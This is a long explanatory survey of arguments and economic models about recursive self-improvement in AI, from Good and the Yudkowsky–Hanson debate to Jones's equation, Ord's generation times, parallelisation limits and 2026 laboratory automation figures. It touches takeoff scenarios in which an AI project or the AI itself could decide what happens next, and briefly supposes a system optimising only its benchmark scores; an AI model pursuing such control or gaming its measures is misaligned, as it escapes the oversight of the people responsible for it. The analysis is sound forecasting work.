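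Percentages of intelligence are hard to interpret because there is no agreed scale for measuring whether one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another. Ord notes that some recent models avoid this problem by tracking how efficiently AI can do research at a human level. In those models, the amount of AI labour can explode, which is not quite what Good had in mind. Ord treats them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

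Good's starting point may be stricter than the argument needs. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection can't write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human intelligence, so a machine well short of genius might still improve itself. But selection had between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms to work with, on one simple estimate. Its success shows that a weak optimiser can produce intelligence, but not that it can do so quickly.

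### What human evolution can show

Human evolution is the only known process that has produced intelligence as general as ours, so it is the obvious place to look for evidence on whether gains in intelligence shrink as intelligence rises. Yudkowsky argues that it shows no sign of this. By his dates, the human line took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to reach modern humans. If intelligence had become much harder to improve as it rose, he would expect the later stage to have taken far longer.

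Brain size gives him some support. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use about a fifth of the body's energy. Our ancestors' brains grew, which suggests that better brain design made additional tissue more valuable. If extra thinking had soon stopped being useful, a more efficient brain would have let them do the same thinking with less tissue, and brains would have shrunk.

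Natural selection used much the same method throughout, and intelligence rose steadily. He then imagines an optimiser that itself becomes more intelligent along the way, which should raise intelligence faster and faster. He also expects engineers to have an easier time than natural selection, because they can plan ahead. Natural selection has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, for example, since half a wheel is little use to an animal.

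The evidence for the slope is thin, however. Fossils don't record intelligence, so nobody knows whether the two stages brought similar gains, and Yudkowsky admits he is estimating roughly from evidence such as tools, campfires and throat shapes. Selection for intelligence may also have grown stronger once hominids competed mainly by outwitting one another, which would hide a rise in difficulty. He replies that the difficulty can't have risen too far, because mutations with very small advantages rarely spread.

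The most recent part of the record supports his argument less well. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and he accepts that selection has not strongly favoured bigger brains in very recent evolutionary history. Difficult childbirth is one possible reason, but he isn't convinced that heads had reached the largest size mothers could deliver. The benefits of extra brain tissue may instead have levelled off.

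Culture complicates the comparison further. People living 50,000 years ago had roughly modern brains, so most of the difference between their technology and ours comes from accumulated knowledge. Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may likewise come from a one-time gain, the ability to pass knowledge on. AI systems that learn from human writing already have much of that benefit and can't gain it again.

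The fossils cover the range from apes to humans, but an intelligence explosion would take place mostly above it. Yudkowsky sees no reason why improvement should suddenly become hard just above the human level, and adds that human thinking is poor in many respects. Most people, for instance, can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is a good argument against a barrier just above human intelligence, but we can infer much less from it about how fast a machine could improve, which depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

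Modern science is a closer comparison than hominid evolution, and here Yudkowsky accepts much of the pessimists' evidence. He suspects that in many fields exponentially growing investment has produced roughly constant yearly progress. But he blames social factors, which he thinks dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive, and mentions the growing difficulty of science as a less cynical explanation. Economists' models include versions of both effects, which Ord calls "stepping on toes" and "fishing out". The distinction matters for AI because a well-organised group of machines might avoid much of the duplication and bureaucracy of human research, but would face the same hard problems. Totals of researchers and output, such as those Bloom and colleagues collected, don't easily separate the two effects.

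### One mind or a whole economy?

Even if improvements stay easy enough to find, they might not accumulate in one place. The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening.

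His real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and early versions of hypertext and on-screen windows. Engelbart hoped that his team would use its own tools to build better ones. The inventions became enormously important by spreading through the computer industry, but Engelbart's laboratory never pulled ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was not recursive enough, because the tools did not improve the team's brains.

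Hanson thought Engelbart's case was typical. Growth has come from many innovations, most of them small, which firms and countries buy or copy from one another. Even a brilliant inventor contributes a tiny part of the total and relies on others for the rest. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with many projects exchanging improvements and none outgrowing the economy around it. He still expected very fast growth, but across the whole economy.

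Yudkowsky agrees that sharing knowledge keeps rivals close together. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. But hominids left chimpanzees behind because the genetic improvements of one species didn't pass to the other. One AI project could similarly leave others behind if projects kept their discoveries secret or built systems too different to use each other's improvements. A project could also advance too quickly for others to catch up. In a deliberately extreme example, Yudkowsky imagines a trick that yields superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it, before any competitor could find it too.

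Yudkowsky also thinks Hanson's models neglect quality. Hanson mostly considered software copies of human brains, which would give the economy more workers but no cleverer ones. Yudkowsky objects that ten chimpanzees can't replace a scientist, and that in 1999 Kasparov beat "the World", a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the Internet. Hanson replied that every model leaves out something important, and that he had left such effects out of a formal model without claiming they were negligible.

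Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw the route AI would take. Yudkowsky later acknowledged his surprise at how far AI capabilities had risen without self-improvement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than work on copying brains. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over the gradualist side of the argument. Several laboratories have stayed close together at the frontier, and ideas move quickly between them, much as Hanson would expect. Yudkowsky had already shifted slightly towards Hanson's view by 2013, after chess programs began to improve faster once their authors shared code. But people did most of the research behind this progress, so it does not test what would happen if AI did most of it.

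In Yudkowsky's scenario, whoever or whatever directed the leading project could decide what happened next, whereas in Hanson's or Christiano's, competition among many firms and governments would determine this, and no one would direct technology.

### Does technology as a whole optimise anything?

An economy that can improve itself without anyone in charge may itself be an optimiser. Land has argued along these lines since the 1990s. In his account, commerce pays for industry, industry expands commerce, and the loop between them drives modern history. He identifies capital with this acceleration, says it has no purpose beyond its own growth, and thinks it is turning into artificial intelligence. He sees people as its raw material and doesn't expect it to keep needing them.

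Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is related to Land's theory but more optimistic. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", and several others started it online in 2022. They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life and civilisation are such forms, and that markets and AI continue the tendency. They conclude that people should help it along. The American investor Marc Andreessen borrowed Land's "techno-capital machine" for a 2023 manifesto, but presented it as a source of abundance for humans.

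This is optimisation in the sense defined above only if the system has a criterion that someone could state in advance. Profit is the strongest candidate because it explains much of what firms develop, but states often have other aims. The British and French governments paid for Concorde largely for prestige and to support their aircraft industries. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the two countries' national airlines bought it, and the rest of the industry kept to slower, cheaper aircraft.

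Governments also change what is profitable. Drug companies mostly neglected rare diseases until 1983, when the US Congress offered tax credits and a period of exclusive sales for new treatments. Companies have since developed hundreds of these treatments. The list of needs in Arthur and Polak's simulation similarly influenced what the program invented. If governments can change some of what the market rewards, the market does not optimise for a fixed criterion of its own.

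Land's supporters could reply that competition settles these conflicts. A state that holds back growth loses wealth and power to states that don't, so whatever helps capital grow wins in the long run. This is Vinge's argument about bans, applied to whole societies, and arms races show that such pressure exists. But competition among the parts needn't give the whole a goal. Natural selection makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes, yet the wood they live in has no goal. Firms that seek profit and states that seek security could likewise produce an economy that has no goal.

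Energy use is no better as a criterion. A forest fire uses energy much faster than a living forest, so a general tendency to use energy wouldn't favour forests, let alone civilisations. And even if physics did favour growing civilisations, that would not oblige anyone to speed up that growth, because a physical tendency doesn't create a duty to further it.

The label "optimiser" therefore fits a firm, a breeding programme or the training of an AI model much better than it fits technology as a whole. Even a sound version of Land's theory would not settle the question of recursive self-improvement. It might explain why companies race to automate AI research, but the resulting speed-up would depend on how hard the remaining improvements are.

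### Continuation, break or separate question?

Someone who accepts some version of this history could see RSI as a continuation of an old trend, as a break from it that takes the human brain out of the loop, or as a claim that needs evidence the trend can't supply.

Kurzweil sees recursive self-improvement as a continuation of the existing trend in technology. When Yudkowsky first met him, he asked why Kurzweil's chart of computing power stayed on the same curve even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep the curve going. If he is right, long-run measures of progress should stay on the same curve when machines take over research from people. This requires problems to get harder at exactly the rate that researchers get cleverer, and Kurzweil gave no reason why they should. Computing has also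 already fallen behind his curve.

Yudkowsky argues that Moore's law described how fast human engineers worked, so he expects the trend to break when different engineers take over. Suppose that people double computing speed every 18 months, and that researchers who run on those computers then do the research instead. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and speed reaches infinity after 36 months. He doesn't trust the figures but thinks the direction is right. Minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would experience the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours, and he finds it absurd to think they would still need 18 months to double computing speed.

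This version doesn't need accelerating returns. Yudkowsky is inclined to doubt that technology would speed up much if brains stayed as they are, and thinks the changes from 2000 to 2100 might then be about as large as those from 1900 to 2000. He predicts a sharp division between systems that can sustain their own improvement and systems that can't. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, which summarises one of his 2008 posts, states that when a process is applied to itself, one should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", where "foom" is his word for an extremely rapid takeoff. Progress at a human pace would be very unlikely.

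AI now does part of the work of building AI, and progress has neither stalled nor exploded. Yudkowsky could answer that people are still involved, but then nobody can test his prediction until AI improves itself without them. A new kind of optimiser could also achieve less than expected. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a sceptic who knows only natural selection doubts that brains will achieve anything very different, and the believer replies that new optimisers have defied expectations before. Yet animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before one species began to accumulate knowledge on a large scale.

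The disagreement is partly about method. Hanson favours what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases because people who reason from the details of a plan tend to be overconfident. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear when the policy changes. Both warnings are sound, but the outside view requires some agreement on which cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry, and an online commenter chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true.

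The remaining possibility is that the case for RSI depends on evidence about AI research itself, which is how Ord and the economists treat it. This approach predicts only that progress will speed up if better AI finds improvements faster than they get harder to find, and that the boost will fade otherwise. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* shows how much is still unknown. It starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that human-led research makes AI about 400 per cent more efficient each year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many would achieve 4,000 per cent, which the essay calls unlikely. If people were already finding most of the practical gains, automation might raise the figure only to 480 per cent.

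We can't tell from history which of those numbers is right, so this is the most defensible of the three approaches. It also means that the broad theory and the forecast about AI don't depend on each other. Yudkowsky rejected the law of accelerating returns but still expected an intelligence explosion, and someone could accept that technology evolves without expecting one.

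## When does a self-improving process run away?

Economists use elasticities to compare how much AI helps research with how much harder improvements become to find. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If a farmer who uses 1 per cent more fertiliser harvests 0.3 per cent more wheat, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to fertiliser is 0.3.

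### Jones's equation

Several recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

Progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and progress is how much A rises in a year. The constant δ measures how productive each researcher is. When economists apply the equation to AI, A usually means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method gets the same results with half the computing power, A doubles.

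The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of researchers. It is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

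Growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls each time technology doubles, by about 24 per cent if β is 0.4 and about 43 per cent if β is 0.8. In Jones's theory, therefore, technology grows steadily only if the number of researchers keeps growing. He thought population growth had supplied the additional researchers.

Growth stays steady when technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, because the gain from extra researchers then cancels the loss from harder ideas. If research effort grows exponentially, its cumulative total ends up growing at the same rate, so λ/β is also r, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Economists can therefore estimate r without knowing λ or β, by dividing a technology's past growth rate by the growth rate of the research behind it. Cunningham and colleagues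 point out that this method requires technology to have grown at a roughly constant rate, which would no longer be true once recursive self-improvement was under way.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI can do all the research itself. The number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power is available and how efficiently they use it:

L = C × A

C is the computing power devoted to research. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

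Progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Better algorithms now raise the growth rate by adding researchers and lower it by using up the easier ideas. If C stays fixed, the growth rate rises with A when λ is greater than β, that is, when r exceeds 1. The mechanism resembles Kremer's population loop, with copies of AI systems in place of people.

Some papers, including Ord's, use r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of for λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ passes β, so the threshold is the same, but other values are not comparable. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

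The table shows what the formula implies if algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. All three columns assume fixed computing power and a λ of 0.6, so they differ only in how fast ideas get harder to find.

| Years after AI takes over | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 6.2 |
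| 3 | 217 | 27 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 81 | 23 |
| 4.5 | 5.6 billion | 140 | 31 |

When β is 0.4, the growth rate doubles after about 2.3 years, and efficiency is then rising ninefold a year instead of threefold. Each later doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before, so the formula reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. When β is 0.8, the growth rate halves after about 4.6 years. After ten years efficiency is still growing by about 41 per cent a year, which is fast by most standards.

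The three columns differ little at first, with the fastest case less than 30 per cent ahead of the slowest after a year. Algorithmic efficiency is so hard to measure that nobody could be sure at that point which column matched reality.

Even when r is below 1, AI researchers can make technology respond much more strongly to outside investment. In the case where β is 0.8, if computing power grew by 20 per cent a year, compounded continuously, efficiency would eventually grow by 60 per cent a year, because every improvement in algorithms adds AI researchers to those the new chips provide. If people did the research and their numbers grew by 20 per cent a year, efficiency would eventually grow by only 15 per cent a year. The faster growth is not self-sustaining, since it would slow as soon as companies stopped adding chips. But a laboratory in this position could see AI speed up its work a great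 deal without being close to an explosion.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

These formulas treat feedback as instantaneous. In them, slightly better algorithms immediately provide slightly more AI researchers, who immediately start making further improvements. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can do any research. Ord argues that economists' models of AI have neglected this generation time, which is the time one complete turn of the loop takes.

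Suppose yearly progress equals A squared and A starts at 1. With instantaneous feedback, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, A rises from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles with each improvement, which is double-exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite. A steeper formula wouldn't change this, because only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum, even one second.

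The β = 0.4 column of the table changes in the same way. If AI researchers can use their improvements only once every three months, algorithmic efficiency rises about 9,000-fold in four and a half years instead of 5.6 billion-fold. By five years, when the original formula has already reached infinity, efficiency has risen about 90,000-fold and its growth is still accelerating.

To reach infinity by a certain date, a loop has to complete infinitely many turns before then. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a loop in 1985. In it, as in Yudkowsky's later example, AIs that do research speed up the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take four years in total, and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

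The roboticist Hans Moravec found that speed does not have to double each generation for a singularity to occur. Suppose again that the first generation takes two years, but that the second is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times and so on. The generations then take about 3.3 years in total, less than in Solomonoff's loop because the early gains are larger. If the second generation is only twice as fast as the first, the third three times and the fourth four times, there is no singularity. The generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and their total eventually passes any number of years. Ord puts the dividing line only slightly above this second pattern, at a speed-up for the nth generation of n × log(n) × log(log(n)) × …, with the product continued indefinitely.

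Ord turned these examples into a theorem about loops that advance in steps. A quantity reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. First, the generation times must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. Second, the quantity must grow without limit as the number of generations increases, although the amount added each time can shrink. If generation times shrink too slowly for their total to be finite, even enormous gains per generation will not produce a singularity.

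Generation times for AI seem very unlikely to shrink to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, and improving the main training run of a new model takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and organise its work, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects these quick improvements to run out if the model stays the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who have studied AI systems that shorten their own training, don't suggest that training times could keep shrinking indefinitely either.

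If Ord is right, an explosion is more likely to take the form of growth that keeps accelerating without reaching infinity, and double-exponential growth is the simplest example. It requires gains to grow more than proportionally to the level already reached, but it doesn't require generation times to shrink to zero. Models with instantaneous feedback can also produce it, but only in a narrow range, for example when progress is proportional to A × log(A). Kurzweil preferred this form because he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

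### From acceleration to a plateau

If each turn of the loop only multiplies efficiency by a fixed factor, the ending is even less dramatic, and Ord finds this ending quite plausible. Suppose each turn doubles efficiency, the first turn takes a year, and each later turn takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With no minimum time per turn, efficiency would become infinite after ten years. If no turn can take less than a tenth of a year, the loop reaches that minimum after 22 doublings, which take about nine years. The growth rate then stops rising, and efficiency continues to grow exponentially, at about a thousandfold a year.

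This faster exponential would eventually level off too. The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or from a lack of training data on some subjects. Ord warns that discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence. An explosion that stopped earlier could leave systems far more capable than today's but still well short of perfect reasoning, and two explosions that began differently might stop at different levels.

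A thousandfold increase every year would overwhelm any society, even though it would never reach infinity. Two of Ord's examples show this when the numbers are worked out. In the first loop, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A never becomes infinite, but if it starts at 1, it has 620 digits after just over two years. In the second loop, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 101 years, but after 99 years it has risen by only about 415. How much to worry about an explosion therefore depends on how much would happen within a few years, not on whether the formula ends in infinity.

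Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring a decade of progress, and Ord thinks that would create many of the dangers of an explosion.

### Why early measurements can mislead

A few years of data can't show which kind of growth AI is heading for, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every later stage. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after that. This could be the start of hyperbolic growth, but if the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure never becomes infinite.

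Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against. He would also want to know whether the elasticity is rising or falling and how much further generation times can shrink. He suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report generation times, especially for their main training runs. Doubling times, which people quote more often, can't replace them. If each turn of a loop takes a year but multiplies efficiency by more than the last turn did, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year.

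The choice of scale also causes confusion. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so by another natural measure, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, they have improved exponentially. People who disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating may therefore be using different scales. It is harder to create or remove a singularity by changing the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm does too.

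However, some measures can become infinite without an intelligence explosion. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

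### Can more researchers always work faster?

Jones's equation also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. This is reasonable when their number doubles over a decade or two, but automation could multiply it far more than that. If λ is 0.6, a million times as many researchers would progress about 4,000 times as fast and finish ten years' work in about 22 hours.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He imagines engineers who want their factory to build robots twice as efficiently. They have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. No number of engineers could finish in ten minutes, because some steps can't begin until others have ended. Better tools could shorten the process. An accurate simulator of the production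 line, for example, would let them test many ideas at once.

Trammell therefore adds a second limit to the standard model. Progress depends either on research effort or on the ability to divide that effort into useful tasks, coordinate them and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. He calls this ability parallelisation technology. His example is Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents, which let one project use more computing power productively. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. With a huge number of AI researchers, coordination could become the tighter one.

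If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds and r above 1 still produces an explosion. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI algorithms, the explosion still happens but is slower. If it improves more slowly than the algorithms, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. If r is below 1, growth on fixed inputs doesn't explode in any of these cases. On this view, r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion driven by more AI researchers.

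Trammell argues that no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter of a large model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross the hardware needed to store them. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Training runs also include calculations that have to happen in order. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single run.

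AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything earlier copies had learned and can read one another's experimental records directly. Trammell accepts that this could bring a large one-time gain. He also lists ways automation could help without adding researchers: AI systems might become better at judging which ideas are promising, and they would presumably not leave to found rival companies. Cognitive diversity could also become an advantage, although it is a weakness today because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr.

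Nobody has measured how quickly parallelisation technology improves. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, to find the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise that size. Until someone does this, forecasts that rely on a constant λ are least reliable for the later stages of an explosion, when the number of AI researchers would be furthest from the historical data.

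### Weak links and growth spurts

The step from better algorithms to more research is also less direct than in L = C × A. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into links, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems make more progress on algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of its links' elasticities.

Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent rise in capability produces 0.5 per cent more progress. The strength of the loop is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β in Jones's equation. If β is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows. If the second link, from capability to progress, strengthened from 0.5 to 0.7, the total would be 1.06 and growth would accelerate. That link is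 the hardest to measure, although the economists derive a rough threshold of 15 per cent more research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's score combining many benchmarks.

Because the elasticities multiply, one very weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. A link can also weaken as the loop repeats. If researchers spend two weeks designing an experiment and two weeks waiting for computers to run it, making design 1 per cent faster speeds up research by about 0.5 per cent. Once AI has cut design time to one day, the same improvement speeds up research by only about 0.07 per cent, because researchers spend nearly all their time waiting. Even instantaneous design would at most double the original pace.

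Here design and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one is little use without more of the other. If researchers can substitute one for the other, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run, the bottleneck is less severe. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in AI research, including computing power for experiments, computing power to run the AI researchers, and human judgment if AI continues to lack research taste. Data could be another, but it may not be a serious limit if, as some researchers think, most algorithmic improvements work by getting more out of the same data.

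AI will probably also be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. Suppose that building a model requires two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. When AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement lowers it to 50.5. AI has made the second process a hundred times as efficient, but overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and it never will unless AI starts to improve the first process too.

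A spurt can also end because a process nears its natural limit. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, no improvement to the program can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. The economists suspect that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as when it makes existing models run faster, and least where checking takes many, as with new designs for neural networks. A company could therefore make very rapid progress for several months and then slow down again. The acceleration would be real, and possibly very important, but it would not show that acceleration would last.

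### Better at research, but at what else?

The loop requires AI to improve only at the skills used in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. Their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate does not include broad capabilities. In principle, AI could keep getting better at optimising training programs without becoming much more useful to a hospital or a building firm.

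This could happen if good data are plentiful for programming but scarce for other kinds of work. Programs are also easy to test automatically, whereas nobody can quickly check whether an AI system has managed a building project well. Each improvement in algorithms would then do less for broad capabilities than the one before. The economists think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They would expect sudden advances in software, games and mathematics, alongside slow progress in messier fields.

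The division is less sharp in practice, as they acknowledge. A system optimizing only its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while people were using it. Either discovery would help in fields where data are scarce. If one came early, a narrow acceleration could soon become broad. Without either discovery, algorithmic efficiency could follow the fastest column of the table above for some time before most people noticed any difference in their own work.

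### Loops that run through the whole economy

The analysis so far has treated computing power as fixed, but AI also helps to design chips, and companies spend some of what they earn from AI on more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's approach to a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive.

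Two sectors can accelerate together even if neither could do so alone. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises progress in software by 0.7 per cent, and that hardware has the same effect on its own progress. Neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. Now suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either sector also raises progress in the other by 0.5 per cent. If both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each rises by 1.2 per cent, so together they accelerate. This requires each sector to help the other, because if better hardware sped up software research but better software did nothing for hardware, growth in hardware would slow down, and growth in software would eventually slow down too.

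With more sectors, the calculation uses a grid of each technology's effect on progress in every other. The test is whether the grid's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This number roughly measures how strongly the sectors reinforce one another once they are all growing in balance. It is 1.2 in the two-sector example.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which technology raises output and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Economic loops can raise AI capabilities even if algorithms don't improve, because extra income can buy more computing power for training. They can also operate within a single firm, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening, since AI companies that earn more can afford more chips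 and data.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, these loops led to a singularity within six years. They assumed that AI fully automates software research and carries out 5 per cent of the automation possible in the other sectors, and they based the numbers on recent trends in AI progress. Five per cent is a small share, which suggests that an explosion might not require robots to take over laboratories and factories first. But full automation of software research is a very large assumption, and the simulation starts from it instead of predicting when it will happen, so the result is not a forecast of a singularity by 2032.

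Davidson and colleagues also examined bottlenecks and found that they don't overturn the result if the automation of further tasks advances fast enough. This is a reasonable answer to the example of the experiment that takes two weeks on a computer, because AI might find a way to shorten that stage too. But it makes the result depend on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that are hardest to automate, and there is the least evidence about those tasks. The model also has no parallelisation limit of the kind Trammell describes, and Ord's point about generation times applies to it. Both objections make an actual singularity less likely without ruling out very fast growth within six years.

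Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out when they compare their theory with data, mainly for simplicity and partly because they expect these loops to be slower than the loop between AI and its own algorithms.

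## Is AI research now accelerating itself?

AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, so the feedback loop exists. Available measurements do not show that it is strong enough to keep speeding itself up without more people and chips. But these measurements are poor. AI companies hold most of the data that would settle the question and publish little of it, and the conclusion of the best calculation so far depends on one disputed number.

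### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Its R&D Automation Index, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 per cent to 26 per cent over about six months to August 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures as evidence that AI is rapidly automating its own development.

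The share of code written by AI does not measure how much faster research gets. Suppose a researcher spends 40 per cent of the week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI instantly does 80 per cent of the coding, the same work still takes 68 per cent of a week, so the researcher works only about 1.5 times as fast. The amount of code is also a poor measure. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but longer programs aren't necessarily better, and people tend to write more code when it takes less effort.

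The index is more relevant because it covers research as well as programming, but it measures who did the work, not how much the work achieved. If a laboratory hands over the easiest quarter of its tasks to AI, its progress may hardly speed up. The company also used its own models to make the ratings, as it notes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026).

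OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI considers AI coding worth the computing power, since its researchers could have used those chips for experiments. But the share may still be modest if it started close to zero, and OpenAI did not report what the extra coding achieved.

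Some evidence on how much AI helps researchers comes from surveys. Anthropic's staff estimated in early 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their own productivity.

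Tests of what AI systems can do without help give mixed results. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. Recent models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run more efficiently. But they do poorly on complicated debugging, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

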